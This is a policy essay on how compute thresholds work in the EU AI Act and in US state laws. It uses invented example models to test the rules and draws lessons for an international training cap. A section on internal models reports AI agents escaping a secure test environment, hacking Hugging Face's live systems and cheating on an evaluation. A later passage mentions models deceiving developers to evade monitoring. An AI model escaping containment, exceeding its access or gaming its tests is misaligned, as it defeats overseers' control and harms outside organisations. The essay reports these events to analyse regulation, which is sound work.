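Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data and for each other, so utilisation is well below 100 per cent. In one example, the European Commission takes a published figure of 200,000 chip-hours for an image model, assumes a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 50 per cent utilisation, and gets about 10²³ FLOP.

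Egret, another invented model, is smaller than Heron, with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Based on its design, pretraining takes 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. Egret's developer then trains it further, for example on coding problems. This adds 20 per cent, or 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and brings the total to 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Because the developer planned the extra training, it should have included it in its estimate before pretraining began.

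The hardware provides a check on the compute count. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at 40 per cent utilisation. At that rate, pretraining takes 2.25 million seconds, or 26 days, and the further training takes about five more days.

An inspector who knew the number of chips and the 26 days would still have to guess the utilisation. At 50 per cent, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put Egret over the threshold before any further training. The inspector could also be out by a factor of two if they assumed the wrong number format, because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision.

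The Commission also permits an error of 30 per cent, measured against the developer's reported estimate. If Egret's developer reports 9 × 10²⁴, the true figure may lie anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. If it reports 1.08 × 10²⁵, the range is 7.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵. Both ranges include 10²⁵, so neither report is enough to place Egret in a tier. Nor is any other reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵. Heron's 2.4 × 10²⁵ is outside this band, and even its lowest possible value, 1.7 × 10²⁵, is above the threshold.

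In practice the EU avoids the problem by relying on developers' own estimates. A developer that honestly estimates its compute to be below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission, but it must keep monitoring its compute in case the total rises.

### When someone else does the further training

The result changes if a different company gives Egret its extra 20 per cent. The European Commission treats a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new model, with the duties that brings, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This is also an indicator rather than a strict rule. For Egret, a third is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the modification uses 1.8 × 10²⁴, so the second company takes on no duties. The original developer doesn't either, because its own model never passed 10²⁵. The modified model has used 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total,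 but nobody has to notify the Commission or assess the model's systemic risks unless the Commission itself designates it.

This gap applies to any model between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, because adding a third to 7.5 × 10²⁴ gives 10²⁵. It would be wider if several companies modified a model in turn, each comparing the compute it added with the total it inherited. Eight modifications that each added just under a third would multiply the total almost tenfold.

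A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it must use a fallback. If the original model has systemic risk, the limit for the modification is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Otherwise it is a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. For Egret the fallback is ninety times stricter than the normal rule, and the second company would become a provider after all. This gives companies that modify models a reason to ask for the figure, and developers who want customers a reason to supply it.

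The Commission made the limit proportional because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed limit would catch routine changes to the largest models and miss drastic changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reached a third of the original compute when it wrote the rule, but it expects more to do so. The fine-tuning by Muennighoff and colleagues was effective with about a 300,000th of the original compute, far below the limit.

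American lawmakers have preferred fixed amounts. Senate Bill 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning: 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Senate Bill 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It applies to developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, so it does not cover a company that adds a little training to another developer's very large model.

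### Staying below the line

Companies tend to cluster just below any size at which legal duties begin. Many French firms stop at 49 employees because a range of labour rules starts at 50. AI developers have the same incentive and can act on it more easily, since they choose the size of a training run in advance and estimate its total compute themselves. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical compute estimate, six lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at or just above the EU's threshold. These six appeared before the EU's duties took effect in August 2025, so they are not evidence of avoidance, but a slightly shorter training run would have put any of them below the threshold.

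A developer that stops just short of a cap complies with the treaty. One that wants a larger model might try to stay under the cap by splitting the work. Under the European rules, splitting a run over time doesn't help, because everything the developer does after pretraining starts counts as part of the same model. Training two halves separately and merging them doesn't help either, since the developer must add the compute behind both.

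Distillation is a better route. Suppose an older model of Egret's size wrote half of Egret's pretraining text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the model only runs forwards, so writing 7.5 trillion tokens takes 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer keeps this text private, Egret's pretraining total rises from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. If the developer generated ten drafts for each one it kept, the total reaches 2.4 × 10²⁵, as much as Heron's. But if the text is publicly accessible, the compute used to generate it doesn't count, and Egret stays at 9 × 10²⁴. The older model's training doesn't count in either case. A developer could therefore train a series of models, each below the threshold and each learning from the one before.

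Counting compute is also difficult when several models share a base. Suppose Egret's developer makes ten specialised versions, for law, medicine and so on, and trains each using a further 2 per cent of the original compute. No single version uses more than 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. But the Commission regards all later development by the same developer as part of one model's life, and on that reading the ten additions sum to 20 per cent and take Egret over the threshold. The alternative is to count each version separately, which matches each version's capabilities better but lets a developer spread a large programme across many versions.

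### What a treaty has to pin down

The Commission can tolerate these unresolved questions because its guidelines aren't binding, it can amend them at any time, it judges unusual cases individually, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. Under a treaty, each government would read an unclear rule in its own favour. The choice of rule alone more than doubles the total for Egret, because of its further training and half-synthetic text.

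| What the parties agree to count | Egret's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Plus further training | 1.08 × 10²⁵ |
| Plus generating the synthetic text | 1.23 × 10²⁵ |
| Plus training the model that wrote it | 2.13 × 10²⁵ |

The treaty should list the stages whose compute counts towards the cap and say that unlisted stages count too, so that a new training method is covered from the start. It should also count integer operations. For hardware-based checks, it should set a default utilisation and number format, and a developer that claims its run differed should have to prove it.

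The parties also have to decide who bears the uncertainty. The cautious choice is to require the top of the error range to stay below the cap. With a cap of 10²⁵ and an error of 30 per cent, nobody could report more than 7.7 × 10²⁴, and Egret's pretraining alone would exceed that limit. If the developer installed meters that cut the error to 5 per cent, it could report up to 9.5 × 10²⁴, and Egret's pretraining would fit. This rule would reward accurate measurement, unlike a flat allowance of 30 per cent.

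A cap also needs to count all the compute used to train a model, including compute used by earlier developers. Otherwise a government could have one laboratory train a model to just below the cap and a second laboratory continue the training. Anyone passing on a model would have to include a record of its compute, and a developer that started from parameters without a record would have to assume a high figure. A similar rule is needed for teacher models used in distillation, although counting a teacher's full training compute against every student would soon make even small models illegal. The parties might count a share of that compute, or require a permit for large-scale distillation.

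Compute is even harder to count for openly released models, because anyone with enough chips can train them further and the added compute will go unrecorded. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s in 2025. If all of it could be used on one model at 40 per cent utilisation, it would repeat Egret's 26 days of pretraining in under four hours. The treaty could hold open models to three-quarters of the cap, so that anyone else would have to add at least a third more compute to exceed the full cap. With a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, Egret's developer could keep the model, which took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but could not publish its parameters.

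## How the EU classifies a model and how a developer can contest it

Egret's planned training would use 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the main threshold in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission therefore presumes that the model has systemic risk, but Egret's developer may try to prove otherwise.

### The test behind the threshold

The legal test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model can meet this test even if no one can identify anything dangerous it does. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that the standard will rise as the most advanced models improve.

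Comparing every new model with the leading models would take a lot of testing, so the Act provides the compute threshold as a shortcut. Lawmakers wrote in the Act's preamble (the European Commission's *Recital 111*) that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk.

Passing the threshold becomes a weaker sign each year that a model is among the most advanced, because the threshold stays fixed while the best models improve. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, about 77 models will have passed it by the end of 2026, and most of those can't be among the most advanced. Each developer could argue that the presumption is wrong for its model, although the Act allows this only "exceptionally". The Commission has the power to raise the threshold, which would solve the problem.

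A relative test suits a law that decides who should have the heaviest duties. It would work badly for a cap, because a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a rival releases a stronger one. A treaty would therefore need tiers based on fixed levels of ability or compute.

### Notice before training

As of July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 52* page gives a developer at most two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold or after the developer learns that it will. In practice, the developer knows beforehand, because it has to reserve chips before a large run. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate total compute before pretraining begins, and to notify it then if the estimate is over 10²⁵ FLOP.

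The notice must give the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe the method used, including any approximations. Egret's developer would report 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would not have to wait for a reply before starting training.

If a developer fails to give the required notification, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative, treat the duties as having applied since the model first met the test, and fine the developer for not notifying.

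### Designation without the threshold

Some models fall outside the presumption, as Egret would if a second company did its last round of training. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk, whatever its compute.

The European Commission must consider a list of criteria in the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the list, which begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or the estimated training cost, time or energy), and the model's kinds of input and output. Later items cover test results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. The law presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. For models that run AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy and tool use can determine the classification.

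Many of these criteria are useful only after release. An unbuilt model has no users or test results, so a treaty body deciding before training would have to rely on the model's planned size, data and compute, and on forecasts of its capabilities.

According to the European Commission, it may act on its own or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are full. According to the Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and reasons and name a contact at the developer. The Commission must inform the AI Board, on which the member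 states sit, before using its investigative powers, but it does not have to act on an alert.

The right to issue an alert is a modest power inside the EU, where the Commission can investigate whenever it likes. It could be more useful between states, because a panel of scientists could flag a suspicious model without any government having to accuse another.

### What classification requires

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model by recognised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These include risks from the model's development, sale and use, according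 to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. Finally, they must report serious incidents and protect the model and the buildings and machines that hold it.

These duties last for the model's whole life, which in the Commission's view begins with the large pretraining run.

### How a developer rebuts the presumption

A developer that disagrees with the presumption must send its arguments along with its notice. It must provide evidence that the model's "specific characteristics" make it an exception, presenting no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The European Commission will assess whether the arguments are well enough supported to call the presumption "manifestly" into question, so raising a reasonable doubt is not enough.

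The developer's more promising argument is that the model won't be among the most advanced. The developer should submit what it knows about the model's abilities, including test scores or, for an untrained model, forecasts of them. A developer can forecast scores by training several small models, plotting their scores against the compute used to train them, and extending the curve to the compute planned for the full model. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the architecture, the data and how they selected it, the training methods, the tools the model will use, and how much text it can handle at once.

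Suppose Egret's developer forecasts a score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when the record is 174. At the recent trend of 16.6 points a year, Egret would be about 17 months behind the leader, a gap well outside the index's margin of error. Egret's compute would also help the developer's case, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. Egret is 8 per cent over, while Heron uses 2.4 times the threshold amount. But the guidelines don't specify how far behind a model must be, or how many models count as the most advanced, so the developer can't be sure that even a good forecast would be enough.

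A developer can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not count safeguards, whether planned or already in place, in support of this argument. Filters and security measures, however good, do not change the model's classification, and the developer may present them only as part of meeting its duties.

This is sensible, though it looks harsh on careful developers, because a safeguard can fail, and a thief or a later modifier can remove it. If a promise of safeguards were enough to escape classification, the developer would also escape the duty to keep checking that they work. A tiered treaty should likewise assign a model's tier by its capability, and the certifying body should consider safeguards only when it decides whether to let anyone build in that tier. Otherwise a government could argue that its well-guarded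 model belongs in a lower tier and avoid certification.

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the developer a draft decision, let it respond, and give it access to the file. The final decision must include reasons. The duties continue to apply in the meantime, so a developer can't delay them by filing a weak case.

Acceptance ends the heavier duties on the day the developer learns of it. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or its information turns out to have been incomplete or wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. This makes it acceptable to decide on forecasts, because the acceptance would no longer protect Egret if it scored 170 instead of 150.

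### What an older law suggests about rebuttals

The formula closely follows the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts extra duties on the largest online platforms. That law presumes a company is a "gatekeeper" based on its size and user numbers, but lets the company argue that, exceptionally, it isn't. The company's arguments must likewise call the presumption manifestly into question.

Companies have won under that standard. In September 2023 the Commission accepted the arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, although all three exceeded the thresholds. It rejected those of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which then challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. The court refused to suspend the decision while it heard the case, and dismissed the challenge in July 2024.

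The older law gives the Commission 45 working days to decide once it has complete information. Neither Article 52 of the AI Act nor the part of the guidelines on contesting a classification sets a deadline. A slow decision does little harm to the public, because the duties apply in the meantime, but a developer with a good case bears the cost of complying until the Commission decides.

### One model's calendar

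In this example, Egret's developer notifies the Commission before training and loses its challenge to the classification. The dates of the Commission's actions are invented because the law doesn't set them.

| Date | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The developer's plan shows a total of 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The two weeks start on the next working day |
| 22 January | It sends the notice, with arguments and forecast scores | It may go ahead without waiting for an answer |
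| 1 February | Pretraining starts | The model's life begins, in the Commission's view |
| 3 March | Further training takes the total past 10²⁵ | The presumption applies, and so do the heavier duties |
| 10 May | The Commission sends a draft rejection | The developer can respond and see the file |
| 1 June | The developer releases Egret in the EU | Lawful if it is meeting its duties |
| 21 June | The Commission rejects the arguments | The duties have applied without a break since 3 March |
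| 31 August | Last day to go to court | The duties continue unless the judges suspend them |

The last date comes from general EU law, which allows two months to challenge a decision and adds ten days for distance. The General Court hears the case, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission has imposed.

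Training finishes on 6 March, more than three months before the decision. This order is harmless if classification only imposes a duty, but it would defeat the purpose of a cap. A treaty would have to require the decision after the notice and before training starts.

Suppose instead that the Commission accepts the arguments on 21 June. The heavier duties end after 110 days. The Commission can still designate Egret later, and does so on 4 October 2027 after an alert from the panel. The duties return when the developer learns of the designation. From 4 April 2028, six months later, the developer can ask the Commission to reassess. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer can ask again six months after that decision.

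A request for reassessment must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. A developer that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start therefore has to go to court instead, within the two months. The most likely new reason is that other models have surpassed Egret.

Oddly, this reassessment is open only to designated models, and Article 52 provides no equivalent for a developer whose arguments failed when it first notified the Commission. Egret could therefore stay in the class long after it stopped being advanced, unless the Commission raised the threshold. A treaty should base a model's exit from a tier on its current state, however it entered, or governments will fight over how it was classified as well as whether it still belongs there.

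### The first months of enforcement

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and had been very cooperative until then. In the requests, the office assumed that companies had already checked whether their models had systemic risk and prepared their documents. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

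Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, so the office must have at least a working idea of which models those are. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of them, subject to trade-secret protection, but no official list appears to be public as of early December 2026. There is also no public record of a developer rebutting the presumption or of the Commission designating a model. How strictly the Commission applies the word "exceptionally" to AI is therefore unknown, and the record of the Digital Markets Act is the best guide.

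The Commission has broad formal powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining a company merely for refusing to answer a request. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which sets out the procedure, evaluators may ask for the source code, the model's parameters and the machines that host it, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They may also have the developer switch off its logging so that it can't see what they are testing.

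When the Commission appoints outside experts as evaluators, it must check for shared ownership or staff and for contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts named by the company can normally see the whole file unredacted, but they may not share it with the company. This arrangement could be useful to a treaty body, which would have to let one government answer evidence from another's laboratories.

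Staffing may be the main limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when the powers took effect. With 77 models over the threshold, each person would have about two to oversee, in addition to any designations and rebuttals. The presumption matters more for an office of that size because it lets the office classify a model without testing it. The office has also issued a *Call for participants* (European Commission) for a workshop on how to evaluate systemic-risk models, which suggests that its methods are still being developed.

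### Models that never leave the company

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, including its flagship, Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. According to Stan, they exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). If the Act covers only models that a company sells, that research model may fall outside it.

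There is a good textual case that the Act covers only models placed on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and its rules on scope exclude research and testing before that point. The definition of a provider also supports this reading, since it covers a body that develops a model and places it on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

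Andrš argues that companies can't assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house, and several parts of the law support this. Under the preamble, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but by the European Commission's summary, one of its three conditions is that the model must not have systemic risk, so a powerful internal model doesn't qualify. The duties to assess risks that stem from development and to notify before training would also make little sense if they began only at release.

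The Commission counts everything that a developer builds from one pretraining run as the same model, so the EU's rules could apply to other models too. On this reading, OpenAI's research model is already on the market if it was built from the same run as a product OpenAI sells in Europe. The argument fails if the research model came from a separate run.

Neither side has a decisive argument. A preamble helps judges interpret a law but can't override its articles, and the Act's definition of putting a system into service for one's own use requires that use to be in the EU. A company that runs an internal model only in California can argue that it has done nothing in Europe. The better reading is probably that the Act covers internal models with some commercial or European connection, but doesn't cover a pure research model abroad until it is released. That leaves a large gap, because companies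 increasingly use their strongest models to develop the next ones. Andrš considers the question of whether the Act covers internal models especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves.

The Commission may soon have to take a position. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

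Another large exclusion in the Act, Article 2(3), covers AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The article mentions systems but not models, so a general-purpose model that a company sells to both banks and an air force stays within the rules. A model that a defence ministry trains for itself would almost certainly fall outside them, since the ministry doesn't place it on the market. Lawmakers justified the exclusion in the preamble on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI.

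No such international law limits the training of AI models today, so a treaty would have to supply it. The treaty couldn't copy either exclusion, because a government laboratory may never sell anything and any government could call a training run military. The duty would have to begin with the training run itself, regardless of who carries it out or why.

### What a treaty could borrow

The presumption is worth copying because it replaces an argument about danger with a number the developer already has. Allowing rebuttal needs more caution. A developer under a tiered cap can already go higher by obtaining a certificate. If developers could also argue that a planned model will be weaker than its compute suggests, they would all try that first, using forecasts that nobody can check until the model exists. Rebuttal makes sense mainly for narrow models. A weather model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP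 can't write computer viruses, and an inspector can confirm from its training data that it will only predict the weather. For general-purpose models, the treaty should leave the certificate as the only way to go higher.

Requiring early notice would also work well in a treaty, although two weeks is too short. The European rule only has to ensure that the Commission knows about a model, whereas a treaty body would have to examine the plan, ask for more information and decide before training starts. The natural time to require notice is when the developer reserves the chips, with a fixed period before it may use them.

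An international cap needs a rule for what happens if that period ends without a decision. In the EU, the duties apply while the Commission considers a developer's challenge, so delay costs the developer money but leaves the public protected. Under a cap, delay stops the training run. A government could obstruct the international body until time ran out, either to get its own model approved if silence counted as permission or to block a rival's if silence counted as refusal. Refusal is the safer default because the body can still grant permission late, while a trained model is hard to take back. But governments will accept that default only if the body can decide by majority vote.

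Placing the burden of proof on the developer may be the most useful part of the European design. The developer knows things about its data, methods and test results that the authority doesn't. The Commission can fine a company that withholds this information, but a treaty body will rarely have such power over a state. It doesn't need that power if the burden is on the applicant, because it can refuse a certificate to a government that won't show its evidence.

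This works only for a government that wants permission. If one state accuses another of training a model in secret, the accused can't prove that no such run exists, and it may refuse to open its military sites whether it is guilty or not. A presumption of guilt would let any party demand access to a rival's most sensitive buildings just by making an allegation. The accuser should have to produce some evidence of a hidden run, such as unexplained power use or missing chips, before the burden of proof shifts.

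## How US laws attach duties to thresholds

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place duties on developers of large AI models once they pass a threshold. Unlike the EU's AI Act, these laws give a developer no procedure for arguing that its model is an exception, so it can normally dispute that the duties apply only if the state takes it to court. All three laws are milder than a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

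### The bill California rejected

The vetoed bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have covered a newly trained model only if it met two tests. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, training had to take more than 10²⁶ operations, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud services. On H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour they cost $139 million, so the bill would have covered the model. If the price fell below $1.44 an hour, the bill would not have covered an identical model. The cost test would therefore have loosened the rule as computing became cheaper.

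Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with tests for critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable such a harm. The developer would judge that risk itself and did not need anyone's permission to proceed. An outside auditor would check its compliance once a year, and the state's Attorney General could sue.

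An earlier draft in the California Legislature included a "limited duty exemption" for developers that could show their model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The exemption was similar to the EU's rebuttal, but it does not appear in the later text.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he thought a model's size was a poor guide to its danger. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used that system in a risky setting.

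The bill already partly addressed the first objection. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute threshold every year, taking into account how much compute had gone into models that seemed likely to cause critical harm. But the agency would have had no power over the $100 million test, which would have changed only with inflation. A cheap model for designing pathogens would have stayed outside the law however low the agency set the compute threshold, so Newsom was right on this point.

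A year after vetoing Senate Bill 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which has the same compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The main difference is that the new law mostly requires developers above the threshold to publish and report information. In its findings, the legislature conceded Newsom's point about smaller models, accepting that those from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

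### Three laws with the same two thresholds

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used the vetoed bill's two tests, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July, becoming the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

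California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *S. 8828* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their definitions. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past the compute threshold. If its revenue is also high enough, it becomes a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
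|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Basic report on each model at release; incident reports; no misleading claims about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection | Same, but no whistleblower rules | Same as California |
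| Extra duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same, and file a disclosure statement every two years | Same, and file a disclosure statement every year |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
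| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Way to contest coverage | Only as a defence in court | Same, plus a hearing before any fine for not filing | Same as New York |

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Because the thresholds match, a company has to work out only once whether it is covered. The duties differ, but it can satisfy all three by following the strictest law on each point.

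The deadlines for reporting incidents differ in when they start as well as in length. California's period starts when an incident is discovered. Illinois's starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, and the same knowledge is enough to start New York's. If engineers find strong signs of an incident on 1 March and confirm it on 11 March, the report is due on 4 March in New York and Illinois, but could be due as late as 26 March in California.

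All three laws also define an incident narrowly. Most kinds involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, may not count if nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1 billion. In their Carnegie report on California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list better incident reporting among the things the state still needs. OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law in August 2026.

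The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer with $500 million, the lowest revenue at which California can fine anyone. The European Commission could fine the same company up to €15 million. SB 1047 would have based the largest penalties on the cost of the model's training compute, at up to 10 per cent for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For the $139 million model, that is up to about $14 million and then $42 million. A penalty based on compute rises with the size of training runs, so it would suit a compute cap better than a fixed sum would.

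### A rich laboratory with little revenue

Osprey, a third invented model, has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so training it took 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its developer is a young laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors. At $2 per chip-hour, the laboratory spent about $290 million training Osprey. Its revenue last year was only $40 million.

In all three states, the laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large frontier developer. When it releases Osprey, it must publish a short report giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of this information describes the model's dangers. The laboratory must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a safety framework,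 published risk assessments or an auditor, and it can use Osprey internally without reporting the risks to anyone.

Smaller developers face no fine under these laws, even for breaching the light duties. Each law sets a civil penalty for failing to report an incident, but only for large developers. If Osprey's developer hid an incident, the Attorney General would have to sue under another law.

Suppose the laboratory releases Osprey in March 2028 and earns $600 million that year. The heavier duties begin on 1 January 2029, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Illinois allows another 90 days before the first audit is due, about a year after Osprey's release. The duties would have applied from the start if a company with enough revenue controlled the laboratory, since the law counts affiliates' revenue. Money from an investor that doesn't control the laboratory makes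 no difference.

A federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have exempted the laboratory altogether. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue was above $50 million, and none of the state laws sets such a floor for every frontier developer.

California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier. Osprey's developer is not behind, and if it can spend $290 million on one training run, it can afford to write a safety plan. The spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would fit this case better. A revenue test would be even less useful in a treaty, since many government laboratories have no sales.

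### Rules that companies write for themselves

Large developers must publish and comply with a framework that explains how they set and test their own capability thresholds, what safeguards follow, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they handle risks from internal use. The state doesn't choose or approve the thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing such documents, even though governments have generally become less willing to regulate AI.

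State laws are clearer than the EU's rules about models that a company never releases. A large developer must review its risk assessments before it uses a model extensively in-house, and must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but they don't have to be released to the public.

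AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The laws also make voluntary promises binding, since a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. But a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, and no official can reject the change. A cautious company that promises a lot is also more likely to violate the law than a careless one that promises little.

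The Illinois audit doesn't remove this problem, because the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, not whether the model is safe. Its independence rules are still useful. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and take no copies. The state receives a redacted report. If it asks for more, it is still entitled only to a redacted version, so the auditor may know of a weakness that the state never learns about.

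A treaty body could work the same way, with inspectors who read secret material on site and report only a conclusion. They would need a published standard to judge that material against. If each government wrote its own framework, an inspector could confirm that a state had followed its rules without learning whether those rules were any good.

Audit requirements also depend on having enough qualified auditors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee considered a version of Senate Bill 53 that delayed audits until 2030 to give the new profession time to grow, but the final law does not require audits. Illinois will require them from 2028. A treaty that makes every new tier depend on certification would need many more qualified people, all before the first decision.

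### Accepting another government's rules

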